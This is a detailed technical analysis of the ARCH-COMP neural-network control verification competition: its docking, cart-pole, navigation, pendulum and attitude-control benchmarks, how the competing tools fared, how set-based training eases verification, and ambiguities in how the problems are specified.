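The slack at the nearest corner also runs out quickly. A deputy that starts there and flies straight at the chief gets 0.4 metres closer every second, which lowers its limit by 0.0008 each second. The gravity terms slow it slightly, but without thrust it would still break the limit after about 11 seconds. The controller therefore has to brake, although a force of about 0.008 newtons is enough to slow the deputy as fast as the limit falls. A tool must prove that the network brakes from every such state, and its calculations have almost no room for error.

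Plots by POLAR's developers suggest that the margin stays small later on. The developers followed a box of states that start about 147 metres from the chief and approach it at 0.24 to 0.28 metres per second in each direction. The velocity axis extends to 0.34 metres per second, so the controller seems to speed the deputy up. At the distances the deputy passes through, the limit is equivalent to 0.33 to 0.35 metres per second in each direction. A controller that keeps the deputy's speed close to the limit gets it to the chief sooner, but is harder to verify.

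### Partial results on docking

No sound tool has proved the property for the full initial set since the problem was added to the competition in 2022, and none has found a violation. No results are listed for CROWN-Reach or immrax, and NNV's developers report the problem as unsolved.

CORA returned "unknown" after 95 seconds in 2026. Its developers write that the simulated runs seem stable while the computed set "explodes over time". Their plot's sₓ axis runs from −50 to 200 metres. If two deputies started at opposite ends of the position range and drifted apart as fast as the starting velocities allow, they would be only 58 metres apart after 40 seconds. Much of CORA's set therefore probably consists of positions the deputy never reaches, including some on the other side of the chief.

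JuliaReach has made the most progress. In 2022 its developers could prove the property only for positions from 87 to 89 metres and velocities from −0.01 to 0.01, about 1/254,000 of the initial set by volume. By 2024 the proof covered all the positions and half of each velocity range, from −0.14 to 0.14, which is a quarter of the volume. The proof took 4 seconds in 2024 and 7 seconds in 2026.

The halved velocity range avoids the hard part of the problem. Its highest speed is 0.14 · √2 = 0.198, just under the 0.2 that the limit allows at any distance. At the nearest corner, the margin below the limit is 28 times larger than for the full set. Splitting each full velocity range in two would give four boxes, each as large as the one JuliaReach has proved. But each would include a starting speed of 0.396, so JuliaReach's proof for the slower box does not suggest that it would succeed on any of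 them.

GoTube's 2024 result covers an initial set with half the original radius. If that means a box with half the width in all four variables, the set has a sixteenth of the original volume and lies inside JuliaReach's set. JuliaReach's proof then covers more initial states, without GoTube's statistical uncertainty.

Only POLAR's developers have reported results for the fast corners. In 2022 they analysed four small boxes, two at the near end of the position range and two at the far end, with both velocities close to either −0.28 or 0.28. One box contains the corner where the deputy starts nearest the chief and flies straight at it. POLAR took about 57 seconds per box and found no violation. The four boxes make up one part in 4,000 of the initial set, and POLAR's developers marked the problem as not verified.

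Covering the full set would take 15,876 boxes of that size, or about ten and a half days on one computer at 57 seconds each. With 64 equally fast machines, it would take about four hours. Four corners are a small sample, so it is unknown whether POLAR would succeed on all the boxes, but the calculation suggests that a large computation could verify docking with a method from 2022. By the same calculation, covering the quadrotor's full set is far beyond what JuliaReach could feasibly compute.

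### Whether the curved limit is to blame

Sasaki and colleagues call the plant and controller relatively simple and attribute the difficulty to the limit, the only nonlinear requirement in the competition. Some evidence supports this view. In 2022 CORA took 4.2 seconds to compute the set for docking and 5.3 seconds to check it against the limit. On TORA and the quadrotor, the corresponding check took a fraction of a second.

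But a set that spans most of an axis 250 metres long would violate a straight limit too, so the curve cannot explain CORA's result. A tool could also avoid the curve by replacing the distance with its lower bound, (sₓ + s_y)/√2, and the speed with its upper bound, the larger of |vₓ| + 0.42|v_y| and |v_y| + 0.42|vₓ|. The resulting limit is slightly stricter but consists only of linear inequalities, which the tools handle on other problems. Every starting state meets this stricter limit, with a slack of 0.006 at the nearest corner. It is not known whether the closed loop meets it for 40 seconds.

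The thin margin explains JuliaReach's failure better than the curved limit does, because JuliaReach succeeds against the same limit when the margin is wide.

In the 2022 and 2024 reports, the organisers mention that some software could not read the steps that scale the docking network's inputs and outputs, because programs differ in how they store networks in the common file format. This may also have played a part.

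### Five hundred steps to balance a pole

In the cart-pole problem, a cart on a short rail balances a pole 0.41 metres long. The network reads the cart's position and speed, the angle of the pole and how fast the angle changes, and it sets the cart's acceleration. For small angles, the equation for the pole is approximately

angular acceleration = 30.6 · angle − 6.2 · f − 0.2 · angular speed,

where f is the network's output. The first term comes from gravity and makes any lean grow. The cart must accelerate in the direction of the lean to get back under the pole, like a hand under a broom. To hold a lean of 0.1 radians, the largest in the initial set, f has to be about 0.5.

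Without control, a small lean of the pole grows by 11 percent in every 0.02-second control period, and by a factor of more than 200 in a second. If a tool did not track how the input depends on the state, this instability would enlarge its computed set at the same rate, by a factor of more than 10²³ over the 500 periods.

The target is equally demanding. The cart's position and the angle start anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and the two speeds between −0.05 and 0.05. Within 8 seconds, the computed set has to shrink by a factor of 100 in position and angle and 50 in angular speed to meet the limit of 0.001, which for the cart is one millimetre from the middle of the rail. It then has to stay within that limit for 100 control periods.

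The problem statement gives the pole's moment of inertia as 0.0105, but its own formula, three quarters of the mass times the squared length, yields 0.0101. The second value makes gravity's effect on the pole about 4 percent stronger. The organisers distribute the equations as code, so the tools probably all use the same value.

### CORA's reduced set and GoTube's full one

CORA's reduced initial set has 40 percent of the original width in each of the four variables, so it covers 2.6 percent (0.4⁴) of the original volume. The proof took 241 seconds in 2025 and 227 seconds in 2026.

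Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also list a 26-second CORA proof for "a smaller initial set" in 2024, but don't give the set's size. The axes of that year's plot cover positions from about −0.02 to 0 and angles from 0 to 0.01, while the angle axes in later plots run from −0.04 to 0.04. CORA's set was apparently much smaller in 2024, and its longer running time since then has allowed it to cover a larger one.

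CORA's result partly supports the organisers' suspicion about the frequent control steps. CORA completes all 500 steps when the initial set is small enough, so the number of steps alone is not the problem. More likely, the errors from a larger set build up over many steps until the controller can no longer damp them. Covering the full set would take at least 81 boxes of the size CORA has proved, three along each variable, or about five hours of computing if they were run one after another. Boxes away from the centre start with the pole leaning further, so they may need more splitting. CORA's developers do not report trying to cover the full set this way.

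CROWN-Reach has returned "unknown" after 6 seconds every year since 2024. Its results since 2025 list the instance as "Balancing" instead of "CartPole", but it appears to be the same problem because the running time is nearly the same and no other missing instance fits the name. JuliaReach and immrax have no result on the problem.

Only GoTube has reported verifying the cart-pole's full initial set, which took 40 seconds in 2024. Its developers name the cart-pole as a system that benefits from a method that doesn't accumulate errors. The result has a confidence level of 90 percent, and no sound tool has confirmed it, but it is the best evidence that the property is true. CROWN-Reach also searched for violating runs and found none.

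### Ticks, question marks and an asterisk

The reports' result tables use a tick for "verified", a cross for "falsified" and a question mark for "unknown". None of these fits a proof that covers only part of the initial set, and the developers have dealt with this in different ways.

| Problem | Tool | States covered | Share of the volume | Mark in the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | JuliaReach | 1 percent of the width in six variables | One trillionth | Tick in 2024, question mark since 2025 |
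| Docking | JuliaReach | All positions, half of each velocity range | 25 percent | Tick in 2024, question mark since 2025 |
| Docking | GoTube (2024) | Half the radius | About 6 percent | Tick |
| Docking | POLAR (2022) | Four corner boxes | 0.025 percent | "Not verified", with an asterisk |
| Cart-pole | CORA (since 2025) | 40 percent of the width in four variables | 2.6 percent | Tick, with an asterisk |

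In 2024, JuliaReach's developers listed the quadrotor and spacecraft problems with a tick and the label "small X0", where X0 is the initial set. In the 2025 report, the same proofs, for the same reduced sets, have question marks and no label. Anyone who compares only the two tables would conclude that JuliaReach could no longer verify two problems it had verified a year earlier.

JuliaReach's 2026 results list a running time of 9.5 seconds next to the question mark for the quadrotor and 7.5 seconds next to the one for docking. According to the developers' text, these are the times of the successful proofs on the reduced sets, though they look like the times of failed attempts on the full problem.

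CORA's cart-pole result has kept its tick in all three years. An asterisk follows the problem's name in the table, but it is explained only in the text several pages later. By the standard that JuliaReach's developers have applied since 2025, this result would be a question mark. The organisers did not count it in 2024, when they wrote that only GoTube had been able to verify the cart-pole problem.

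GoTube's table has a tick for an even weaker result. One of its two docking entries, "full initial set trajectories only", means that the tool built a tube around the runs from the full set. GoTube did not verify the speed limit for that set, so the tick does not stand for any proved property.

A question mark is the right verdict on the problem as posed, because a property that holds for a quarter of the starting states may fail for the rest. But it gives JuliaReach's docking proof the same mark as CORA's attempt on that problem, in which the computed set grew out of control and the tool proved nothing. A separate column for the share of the initial set that each tool verified would show the difference.

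Such a share would still need careful interpretation, because some parts of the initial set are harder to verify than others. In the docking problem, the fast starting states have the smallest margin, and JuliaReach's 25 percent leaves them out. The cart-pole proof omits the starting states where the pole leans most. Widths can mislead too, because a set with 40 percent of the width in each variable has only a fortieth of the volume.

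## The navigation task, where training decides how hard the proof is

The organisers set the navigation task to compare ways of training a controller. Its two networks are the same size, steer the same robot and must meet the same property from the same initial set. One comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other from a variant that trains on whole sets of states. In 2026 CORA needed nearly seven minutes to verify the first and about two seconds to verify the second.

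### The way around the obstacle

The robot's state consists of its position x and y, its heading θ and its speed ν:

ẋ = ν cos θ, ẏ = ν sin θ, θ̇ = u₁, ν̇ = u₂.

Every 0.2 seconds the network reads all four variables and sets the turning rate u₁ and the acceleration u₂, each between −1 and 1. The robot starts at rest, with a heading of exactly zero and x and y each between 2.9 and 3.1. After 6 seconds, or 30 control periods, both coordinates must be between −0.5 and 0.5. Until then the robot must stay out of the square where both are between 1 and 2.

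The obstacle blocks the straight line from the start to the goal, but the path around one of its corners is only slightly longer, at about 4.5 compared with 4.2. The robot starts facing away from the goal. It can turn 135 degrees, which takes at least 2.4 seconds, or turn 45 degrees and reverse, since the equations allow negative speeds. At full acceleration it covers 4.5 in 3 seconds, so either manoeuvre fits into the 6 seconds.

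As with the quadrotor, the position affects the motion only through the network. All the robots start with the same heading and speed. If the network gave them all the same commands, they would move in parallel, and the set of positions would stay 0.2 wide. The goal is 1 wide, so the set can grow at most fivefold. Nearly all of its growth comes from differences between the commands, whether real or added by the tool's enclosure of the network.

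Small errors in the turning command add up quickly. If a tool's range for the command is too wide by 0.05 on either side, and the tool cannot rule out an error of that size in the same direction throughout, the heading is uncertain by 0.3 radians after 6 seconds. A robot that travels a distance of 4.5 at constant speed could by then be almost 0.7 off course, and the goal extends only 0.5 from its centre.

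### Training on sets of states

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) starts from a standard algorithm with two networks. The actor is the controller, and the critic estimates the total future reward for taking a given action in a given state. While the actor controls the system, the algorithm stores each state, action, reward and next state. It uses these records to train the critic to predict rewards and the actor to choose actions that the critic rates highly.

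The set-based part comes from Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, who developed it for networks that classify inputs. In the simpler of the two reinforcement learning variants, only the actor works with sets:

1. The algorithm puts a box around the current state. The box contains every reading that is off by at most ε in each variable.
2. It passes the box through the actor as a zonotope and encloses each ReLU neuron in the same straight band that JuliaReach uses. The result is a set of commands with a centre c.
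3. The system carries out the command at the centre, and the critic rates that command.
4. The algorithm adjusts the actor to increase the critic's rating and to shrink the set of commands.

For the robot's two commands, the actor therefore maximises

Q(s, c) − (η/ε) · (ln d₁ + ln d₂).

Q(s, c) is the critic's rating of the central command in state s, d₁ and d₂ are the widths of the computed ranges for the two commands, and η sets the weight of the penalty. Because of the logarithm, halving a width reduces the penalty by the same amount whether the range is wide or narrow.

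Training adjusts a network's weights along a gradient, the direction in which the result improves. Ordinary training computes one gradient per example, but here every point in the set of commands has its own. The first term moves the whole set towards better commands, and the penalty pulls each point towards the centre. The algorithm passes this set of gradients back through the layers to update the weights. Koller and colleagues contrast this with earlier robust training methods, which also computed bounds on the output but reduced them to a single gradient.

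The second variant also passes sets through the critic and penalises the width of its ratings. The competition's problem statement does not specify which variant produced the robust controller. It calls the method adversarial training, but Wendl and colleagues use that term for the other methods in their comparison, which train on individual wrong readings chosen to mislead the network.

### Why a smaller output set helps the tools

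A computed range of commands can be wide because the network reacts strongly to small changes in its reading, or because the enclosure adds commands that the network never gives. The penalty reduces both effects because it applies to the computed range.

Three tiny networks show the difference. Each receives one reading s, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and r stands for a ReLU neuron.

| Network | True range of u | Computed range of u | Logarithm of the computed width |
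|---|---|---|---|
| u = r(s) − r(−s) | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.15 to 0.15 | −1.2 |
| u = r(s + 1) − 1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −1.6 |
| u = r(0.5s + 1) − 1 | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 | −2.3 |

The first two networks give exactly the same command, u = s, for every reading in the range, so ordinary training does not favour either. But both neurons in the first network have an input range that includes zero, so each needs an approximation, and the errors add up to 0.05 on either side. The neuron in the second network always has a positive input and needs no approximation, so the penalty favours that network.

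It favours the third network even more, but that network reacts only half as strongly to the reading. The weaker reaction is sometimes harmless and sometimes makes the controller sluggish. The weight η determines how much control performance training gives up for a narrower range.

The benefit carries over from one control period to the next in a closed loop, although the penalty covers only a single reading and does not involve the plant's equations.

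### Results from 2024 to 2026

The table gives the times in seconds for "verified" verdicts, all from the competition's server. The times for the first three tools are from 2026, as reported by Sasaki and colleagues. The time for immrax is also from 2026, and NNV's is from 2025.

| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 (recursive splitting) | 2.3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 (640 boxes) | 22.5 (25 boxes) |
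| JuliaReach | Not verified | 7.6 |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | No result | 32.6 (225 boxes) |
| NNV (2025) | Not verified | 405.3 |

CORA is about 180 times faster on the robust controller than on the standard one. If analyzing one box takes about as long as the whole proof for the robust controller, CORA's time on the standard controller equals about 180 analyses, including those that failed and led to further splits.

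CROWN-Reach takes only six times as long on the standard controller as on the robust one, but the difference in work is larger. Its developers split the initial set into 640 boxes (40 by 16) for the standard controller and 25 (5 by 5) for the robust one, a factor of 26. The tool analyses boxes in parallel, so 25 boxes probably leave much of the server idle. Even 640 boxes are manageable here because only x and y vary at the start.

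JuliaReach's failure on the standard controller may partly reflect how much computing time its developers were willing to use. At 7.6 seconds per box, 640 boxes run in sequence would take about 80 minutes, twice as long as the tool's double pendulum proof took in 2025. JuliaReach might also need smaller boxes than CROWN-Reach, and its developers do not report whether or how finely they split the set.

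In the 2024 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, from the problem's first year, CORA returned "unknown" on the standard controller after 8 seconds and found no violating run. In 2025, with recursive splitting, it verified the same controller in 423 seconds. CROWN-Reach had already proved the property in 2024. CORA's time for the robust controller fell from 14 seconds in 2024 to 2 seconds in 2025, after its developers retuned the settings.

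In 2024, GoTube verified the standard controller in 5.02 seconds and the robust one in 4.99. Its statistical method does not enclose neurons, so a network that is easier to enclose saves it no time. This fits the explanation that the robust controller's advantage comes mainly from being easier to enclose.

### What one pair of networks can show

The plant, the property and the size of the networks are the same, so the difference in difficulty must come from the weights. The robust controller is also easier to verify with tools other than CORA, although Wendl and colleagues implemented their training in CORA and used its kind of sets. CROWN-Reach needs far fewer boxes for the robust controller, and JuliaReach and NNV verify only that one. However, the tools are not fully independent tests, because all of them benefit when the neurons' input ranges shrink.

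It is less clear how much of the difference is due to the training method. Reinforcement learning starts from random weights and explores at random, so two runs of the same method produce different networks. A second ordinary controller might be much easier or much harder to verify than the first. The competition has only one network of each kind, which is too few to separate the effect of the method from this variation.

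A route that passes the obstacle at a wide distance and ends near the middle of the goal also leaves a tool more room for error than one that cuts the corner. The reports do not give either controller's smallest distance from the obstacle. If the robust controller keeps further away, part of its advantage comes from the route, and it would be easier to verify even with an equally loose enclosure of the network.

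The method trains the controller to handle wrong readings at every step, whereas in the competition the readings are exact and only the starting position is uncertain. Wendl and colleagues show an ordinary controller hitting the obstacle when its readings are slightly off. A version of the task with noisy readings might therefore produce different verdicts for the two controllers, as well as different running times.

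The two networks come from the Munich group that develops CORA. The paper by Wendl and colleagues is not a second source for the comparison across tools, because its verification times match the competition's 2024 and 2025 results to the hundredth of a second. The paper gives the hidden layers as 64 and 32 neurons, while the competition reports give 64 and 64, so one description is probably wrong for these networks.

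### More controllers, and the cost in performance

In the same paper, Wendl and colleagues tested the method more broadly by training controllers for four tasks: navigation, an inverted pendulum, and quadrotors that move in one and two dimensions. They repeated the training with five random seeds to reduce the influence of chance on the results. For each controller, CORA computed a guaranteed minimum total reward when every reading may be off by up to a given amount.

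The set-based controllers could be verified with reading errors up to nine times larger than the other controllers could. Controllers from three adversarial training methods did well against the attacks they had trained on, but their guaranteed minimum was no better than that of ordinary training. This is much stronger evidence than a single pair of networks would provide, but the method's inventors measured the result with their own tool.

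The variant that penalises only the actor's output gave the best guarantees for large reading errors but produced more cautious controllers, which can do worse than ordinary ones when errors are small or absent. The one-dimensional quadrotor, for example, climbed more slowly and reached its goal later. Adding the penalty on the critic's ratings recovered some of the lost performance.

The competition cannot detect such a loss because it checks only whether the robot avoids the obstacle and is inside the goal at 6 seconds. A controller that wastes energy or takes an awkward route can still pass.

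Training with sets also takes longer. On the navigation task, ten rounds of training took 2.4 seconds with the ordinary method, 4.4 seconds with sets in the actor only and 12.4 seconds with sets in both networks. The extra time is worth spending on a system that someone has to verify if it saves minutes or hours of proof.

Whether the method helps with much more complex plants is harder to establish. Wendl and colleagues also trained a controller for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and it withstood attacks better than the controllers they compared it with. Existing tools cannot verify such a system, so this result shows resistance only to the attacks tested.

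Other work also builds verification into training. According to Sasaki and colleagues, immrax can train networks to have specific guarantees in the closed loop, so the training also includes the plant. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies the set-based approach to barrier certificates, which are boundaries the system cannot cross and can prove safety without a time limit.

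## Single pendulum and attitude control, where tools disagree

On the navigation task, the tools differ only in whether they find a proof, but on the single pendulum and attitude control their reported results conflict. In the 2026 report by Sasaki and colleagues, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verify both properties, while immrax's results table lists both as falsified. The pendulum conflict has a clear cause, but the tools may not actually disagree on attitude control.

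### The pendulum's deadline

The single pendulum is a rod 0.5 long with a ball of mass 0.5 at its upper end and a motor at its base. With θ as the angle from upright, the equation of motion is

θ̈ = 2 sin θ + 8T.

The first term is gravity, which pulls a leaning rod further down, and T is the motor's torque. Every 0.05 seconds the network reads the angle and the angular speed and sets T. The rod starts at an angle between 1.0 and 1.175 radians (57 to 67 degrees) and may be falling outwards at up to 0.2 radians per second. From 0.5 to 1 second, the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian.

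The hardest starting state is the upper corner, with an angle of 1.175 and a speed of 0.2. At that speed the rod would be at 1.275 after half a second. To reach 1 instead, it needs a steady acceleration of 2.2 towards upright. Gravity accelerates it the other way at about 1.8, so the motor has to supply about 4.

The network barely meets this requirement. When starting angles up to 1.2 were allowed, the rod could be too late to meet it. Manzanas Lopez et al. (2023) report that JuliaReach found a violation from the upper corner of the starting set within eleven control periods, and the requirement first applies in the eleventh. The organisers lowered the largest starting angle to 1.175 in 2024, and since then every tool that models sample-and-hold control and has a result has verified the property.

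| Tool | Verdict | Time | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-Reach (2026) | Verified | 0.6 s | No split reported |
| CORA (2026) | Verified | 4.1 s | No split reported |
| JuliaReach (2026) | Verified | 4.1 s | 12 |
| NNV (2025) | Verified | 99 s | 1,400 |
| GoTube (2024) | Verified with 90 percent confidence | 2.2 s | Not applicable |
| immrax (2026) | Falsified, under continuous feedback | 0.03 s | No split reported |

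NNV's boxes measure only 0.005 by 0.005, which fits a property with so little room for error.

### Why the same network can pass and fail

immrax's developers let the network adjust the torque at every instant. They plot a simulated run from the upper corner that is still above 1 after 0.5 seconds. The simulation has no error bounds, but it is good evidence that the network misses the deadline under continuous feedback.

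It may seem odd that the network does better with older information. A simple rule in place of the network shows how this can happen:

T = −0.5θ − 0.4θ̇.

The table gives the rod's angle from the upper corner under this rule, calculated from the equation of motion.

| Time | Torque held for 0.05 seconds | Torque adjusted continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.175 | 1.175 |
| 0.2 s | 1.154 | 1.158 |
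| 0.4 s | 1.056 | 1.067 |
| 0.5 s | 0.994 | 1.008 |

At the start the rule pulls the rod towards upright with a torque of 0.67. As the rod swings back, the rule reduces the torque to avoid overshooting, and after half a second of continuous feedback it is down to 0.26. Under sample-and-hold, the torque is based on a reading up to 0.05 seconds old. The older reading gives a stronger torque, so the rod comes back slightly sooner, passing 1 at about 0.49 seconds, compared with 0.51 under continuous feedback.

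Under sample-and-hold, the rule also fails if the rod starts at 1.2, because the rod is still at about 1.01 at the deadline. The rule therefore reproduces all three verdicts on the real network: false from 1.2 and true from 1.175 under sample-and-hold, and false from 1.175 under continuous feedback. The network differs from this rule, and its exact margins are unknown, but any controller that eases off as the rod returns will show the same effect.

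With the rule, only about half a percent of the starting states arrive late under continuous feedback, all of them next to the upper corner. A controller that followed the same rule but read the state every 0.01 seconds would also be late. Whether the property holds therefore depends partly on the control period, and shortening it could cause a verified pendulum to violate the property.

The problem statement also allows a third version, in discrete time. It replaces the equation of motion with forward Euler steps, in which the angle and the speed each change at a constant rate for a whole control period. Under the example rule, the rod is at 1.013 at step 10 in this version, so the property fails here too. No 2026 entrant reports using it for the pendulum.

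Both verdicts on the pendulum can therefore be correct, because they concern different systems. The competition's problem uses sample-and-hold control, since the statement prescribes a control period. However, the general equation at the start of each recent category report applies the network to the state at time t, which is continuous feedback, and sampling appears only in a figure and a remark beside it.

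The difference between the two kinds of feedback matters less for immrax's four "verified" results when the margin is wide. In the example, the two kinds put the rod 0.014 radians apart after half a second, which is enough to change whether a property with a margin of 0.006 holds. In the cruise control problem, the cars start with at least 26 metres to spare, and a delay of a tenth of a second in the commands is very unlikely to use up that margin. immrax's proof is then strong evidence that the property also holds for the sampled system, though it doesn't prove it.

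### Attitude control and a specification that contradicts itself

In the attitude control problem, a network turns a rigid body, such as a satellite, by setting three torques every 0.1 seconds. The state consists of three angular velocities, ω₁ to ω₃, and three Rodrigues parameters, ψ₁ to ψ₃, which describe the body's orientation. The network learned from a known nonlinear controller. The initial set is only 0.01 wide in each variable.

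| Variable | Start | Unsafe range |
|---|---|---|
| ω₁ | −0.45 to −0.44 | −0.2 to 0 |
| ω₂ | −0.55 to −0.54 | −0.5 to −0.4 |
| ω₃ | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0 to 0.2 |
| ψ₁ | −0.75 to −0.74 | −0.7 to −0.6 |
| ψ₂ | 0.85 to 0.86 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| ψ₃ | −0.65 to −0.64 | −0.4 to −0.2 |

The state is unsafe only when all six variables are in their unsafe ranges at the same time. Each range lies between the variable's starting value and zero. A controller that brings the body to rest may therefore take every variable through its range, but it can do so at different times. According to the printed equations, ψ₃ at first moves towards its unsafe range at about 0.44 per second, while ψ₁ moves away from its unsafe range at about 0.40 per second.

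The specification requires that the body not reach the unsafe set within 3 seconds, but another sentence in it reads, "We want to show that the above specification does not hold." Taken literally, the task is to show that the body does reach the unsafe set. Both sentences have been in the category reports since at least 2023.

Most developers have followed the first sentence. In 2026, CORA took 5.2 seconds to verify that the body avoids the unsafe set, CROWN-Reach took 3.2 seconds and JuliaReach took 7.2. GoTube reached the same verdict in 2024, with its usual 90 percent confidence. NNV has not proved this.

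The results for immrax are harder to interpret, because different parts of the same reports disagree.

| Where | What it gives for immrax |
|---|---|
| Results tables, 2025 and 2026 | Falsified |
| Developers' text, 2025 and 2026 | "We were able to verify the benchmark" |
| Developers' figure, 2025 and 2026 | A computed reachable set, with no violating run mentioned |
| Organisers' discussion, 2025 | Counterexamples on both the pendulum and attitude control |
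| Organisers' discussion, 2026 | Different outcomes because of continuous feedback |

Continuous feedback could explain a real violation, as it does for the pendulum. Such a small change would matter only if the body passed very close to the unsafe set under sample-and-hold, and the reports do not give that distance.

The developers' text suggests otherwise. The only method they name, from *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2025), computes an overapproximation of the reachable set, which proves a violation only if the whole overapproximation is inside the unsafe box at some moment. For the pendulum, by contrast, the developers write that the controller fails and show a failing run.

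The contradictory specification may also explain the conflict. If immrax's developers took its second sentence as the task, a cross in the table could mean that the body does not reach the unsafe set, which would agree with their text and with the other tools. The organisers, reading the cross in the usual way, would then have described a counterexample that nobody found. This is a guess, and an error in the table is just as possible. The reports do not resolve the conflict, and the 2026 edition repeated both the table entry and the text. Until someone reruns immrax's archived code, its result on attitude control should not count for or against the property.

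### The formula that the tools did not run

A third kind of mismatch affects one of the TORA controllers. The network's output f has to be scaled to give the arm's acceleration u, and the problem statement prints the same formula for both small controllers:

u = 11 · f.

This suits the controller that ends in a tanh function, whose output runs from −1 to 1, so that u runs from −11 to 11. The other controller ends in a sigmoid, whose output runs from 0 to 1. With the printed formula, its u would never be negative, and the network could speed the arm up in one direction but never push it in the other. In the 2024 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, CROWN-Reach's developers explain in a figure caption that the competition actually used

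u = 22 · (f − 0.5),

which again gives a range from −11 to 11. An output of 0.5 then means no acceleration. Under the printed formula it would mean 5.5, enough to change the arm's angular speed by 2.75 in a single control period.

The difference could change the verdict. Without any force from the arm, a cart that starts in the middle of the initial set would be at position 0.206 after 5 seconds, just outside the target's limit of 0.2. The arm's force has to bring the cart into the target, so the result depends on how the arm moves. No tool has a published verdict for the printed version. The 2025 and 2026 reports still print the old formula but no longer include the caption that corrected it.

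Someone who wrote a new tool from the printed statement alone might therefore falsify a property that all four tools verified in 2026, with no error in the code. Two further statements leave similar room for interpretation:

- The cart-pole controller has a "latency" of 0.02 seconds, whereas other problems have a control period or sampling time. A latency would normally mean a delay between reading the state and acting on it, which makes a different system.
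- The unicycle's acceleration includes a small error w between −0.0001 and 0.0001. The statement does not specify whether w can change during a run, and JuliaReach's developers treat it as an unknown constant. Here the choice is almost harmless, since such an error can change the speed by at most 0.001 in 10 seconds.

### What a standard format would fix

The organisers currently distribute the plants as program code, such as MATLAB functions, the networks in several file formats, and the properties in a plain text file. One of the network formats is ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks, but the 2025 and 2026 reports list the two small TORA controllers as unavailable in it.

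In the 2025 report, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues discuss two possible improvements. The first is a machine-readable format modelled on VNN-LIB, which the competition for verifying networks in isolation already uses. It would specify the initial set and whether the property is about safety, reaching a target or avoiding a region. The second is a single file that also describes how the controller and the plant are connected and the length of the control period. The organisers hope this would help automate the runs and make it easier for new tools to enter. Sasaki and colleagues repeat both ideas in 2026.

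The first format would settle the attitude control problem, because an entry for a region to avoid has one meaning and no second sentence could reverse it. The single file would settle the pendulum problem by specifying that the controller samples every 0.05 seconds. immrax could still analyse continuous feedback, but its result would belong to a different file, and the organisers could list it separately from verdicts on the sampled system.

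Neither proposal covers output scaling, which caused the TORA mismatch. The organisers would have to store the scaling in the network file. They did this for the docking controller, but some software could not read the scaling steps, so a shared format also needs a precise list of the operations that every tool must support.

A format would not catch a wrong number. If the file gave the pendulum's deadline as 10 seconds instead of 0.5, as the 2020 statement in effect did, every tool would prove or refute the wrong property, and they would all agree. Nor would a format prevent a report's tables and text from contradicting each other, as they do for immrax. In 2024 the organisers planned to generate the results section, including its tables and figures, automatically from the submissions. That would at least ensure that the marks in a table match what the programs returned.

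## How results are compared across tools and years

Until 2022, each team timed its tool on its own computer, so a difference between two tools' times could come from the hardware alone. Since 2023, all the AINNCS tools have run on one server, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues introduced that year to make comparisons fairer. Since at least 2024 it has been the same machine, with a 64-core AMD EPYC 7742 processor and 995 gigabytes of memory. The times still depend on how much of the processor a tool uses and how well its developers have tuned it.

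### From a zip file to a public archive

The server runs every tool in Docker, a program that gives software a sealed environment with its own copies of all the libraries it needs. Ladner (2025), in *ARCH-COMP’25 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, describes the steps:

1. The developers pack their tool into a zip file with a Dockerfile, which lists the libraries and settings the tool requires.
2. They upload the file to a website, and the system passes it on to the server.
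3. The server builds the environment and runs the tool on the problems.
4. The system collects the verdicts, times and plots, and shows them to the developers together with a log of the whole run.
5. The developers either correct the package and submit it again, or publish the results. The system then copies the package and its output to a public archive, sorted by year, category and tool.

The developers see their results first, so they can fix a crash or a missing library. They could also submit the same package several times and publish the fastest run. Ladner mentions no limit on the number of attempts.

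The archive is meant to keep the tools usable. Holzinger and Ladner point out that research code tends to break as its dependencies change, until even its authors cannot reproduce their results. Each archived package contains a script that repeats the whole evaluation. In 2026, three of the seven ARCH-COMP categories used the system, including AINNCS. Tobias Ladner, who built and runs the server that times the tools, also develops CORA, one of the competing tools. Any team can check for bias by rerunning a rival's archived package on its own hardware.

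### What "repeatable" certifies

Holzinger and Ladner rated all four AINNCS tools repeatable in 2026, meaning that each package runs on a computer other than its developers' own and produces the output they expect. The results therefore cannot depend on an unpublished version of the code or on a file that exists only on one computer.

The label does not show that a tool's verdicts are correct. A tool with a mistake in its mathematics would print the same wrong "verified" on every run and pass the check. The check also does not compare a report's tables with its text. immrax received the label in 2025 and 2026, although in both years its table and its developers' text contradict each other on attitude control.

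Readers can use the archive to check verdicts. They can check a "falsified" verdict by simulating the run again from its starting state. A "verified" verdict takes more work, because they have to examine the code or prove the property with a different tool.

### How far the times can be compared

CROWN-Reach's times give a rough measure of how consistent run times are on the server, because its developers have reported the same splits every year since 2024. On its five longest proofs, which take between 10 seconds and an hour, the times differ by less than 10 percent over the three years. Shorter runs vary more. TORA with the sigmoid controller took 6.2 seconds in 2024, 5.3 in 2025 and 7.1 in 2026. A difference of a third between two runs of a few seconds is therefore probably noise.

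Much larger differences can come from how a tool uses the 64 cores. On the double pendulum's "less robust" controller, JuliaReach took 12 times as long as CROWN-Reach in 2026, but it analysed its 72 boxes one after another. If the boxes took equally long and did not slow each other down, JuliaReach could finish them in two rounds on 64 cores, or about 23 seconds, compared with 67 seconds for CROWN-Reach.

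The comparison could also reverse if it were based on total processor time. CROWN-Reach's 67 seconds would amount to about 4,300 seconds of processor time if it kept every core busy, five times as much as JuliaReach used. The category reports give only elapsed time, which matters to someone waiting for an answer but is a poor measure of a method's efficiency.

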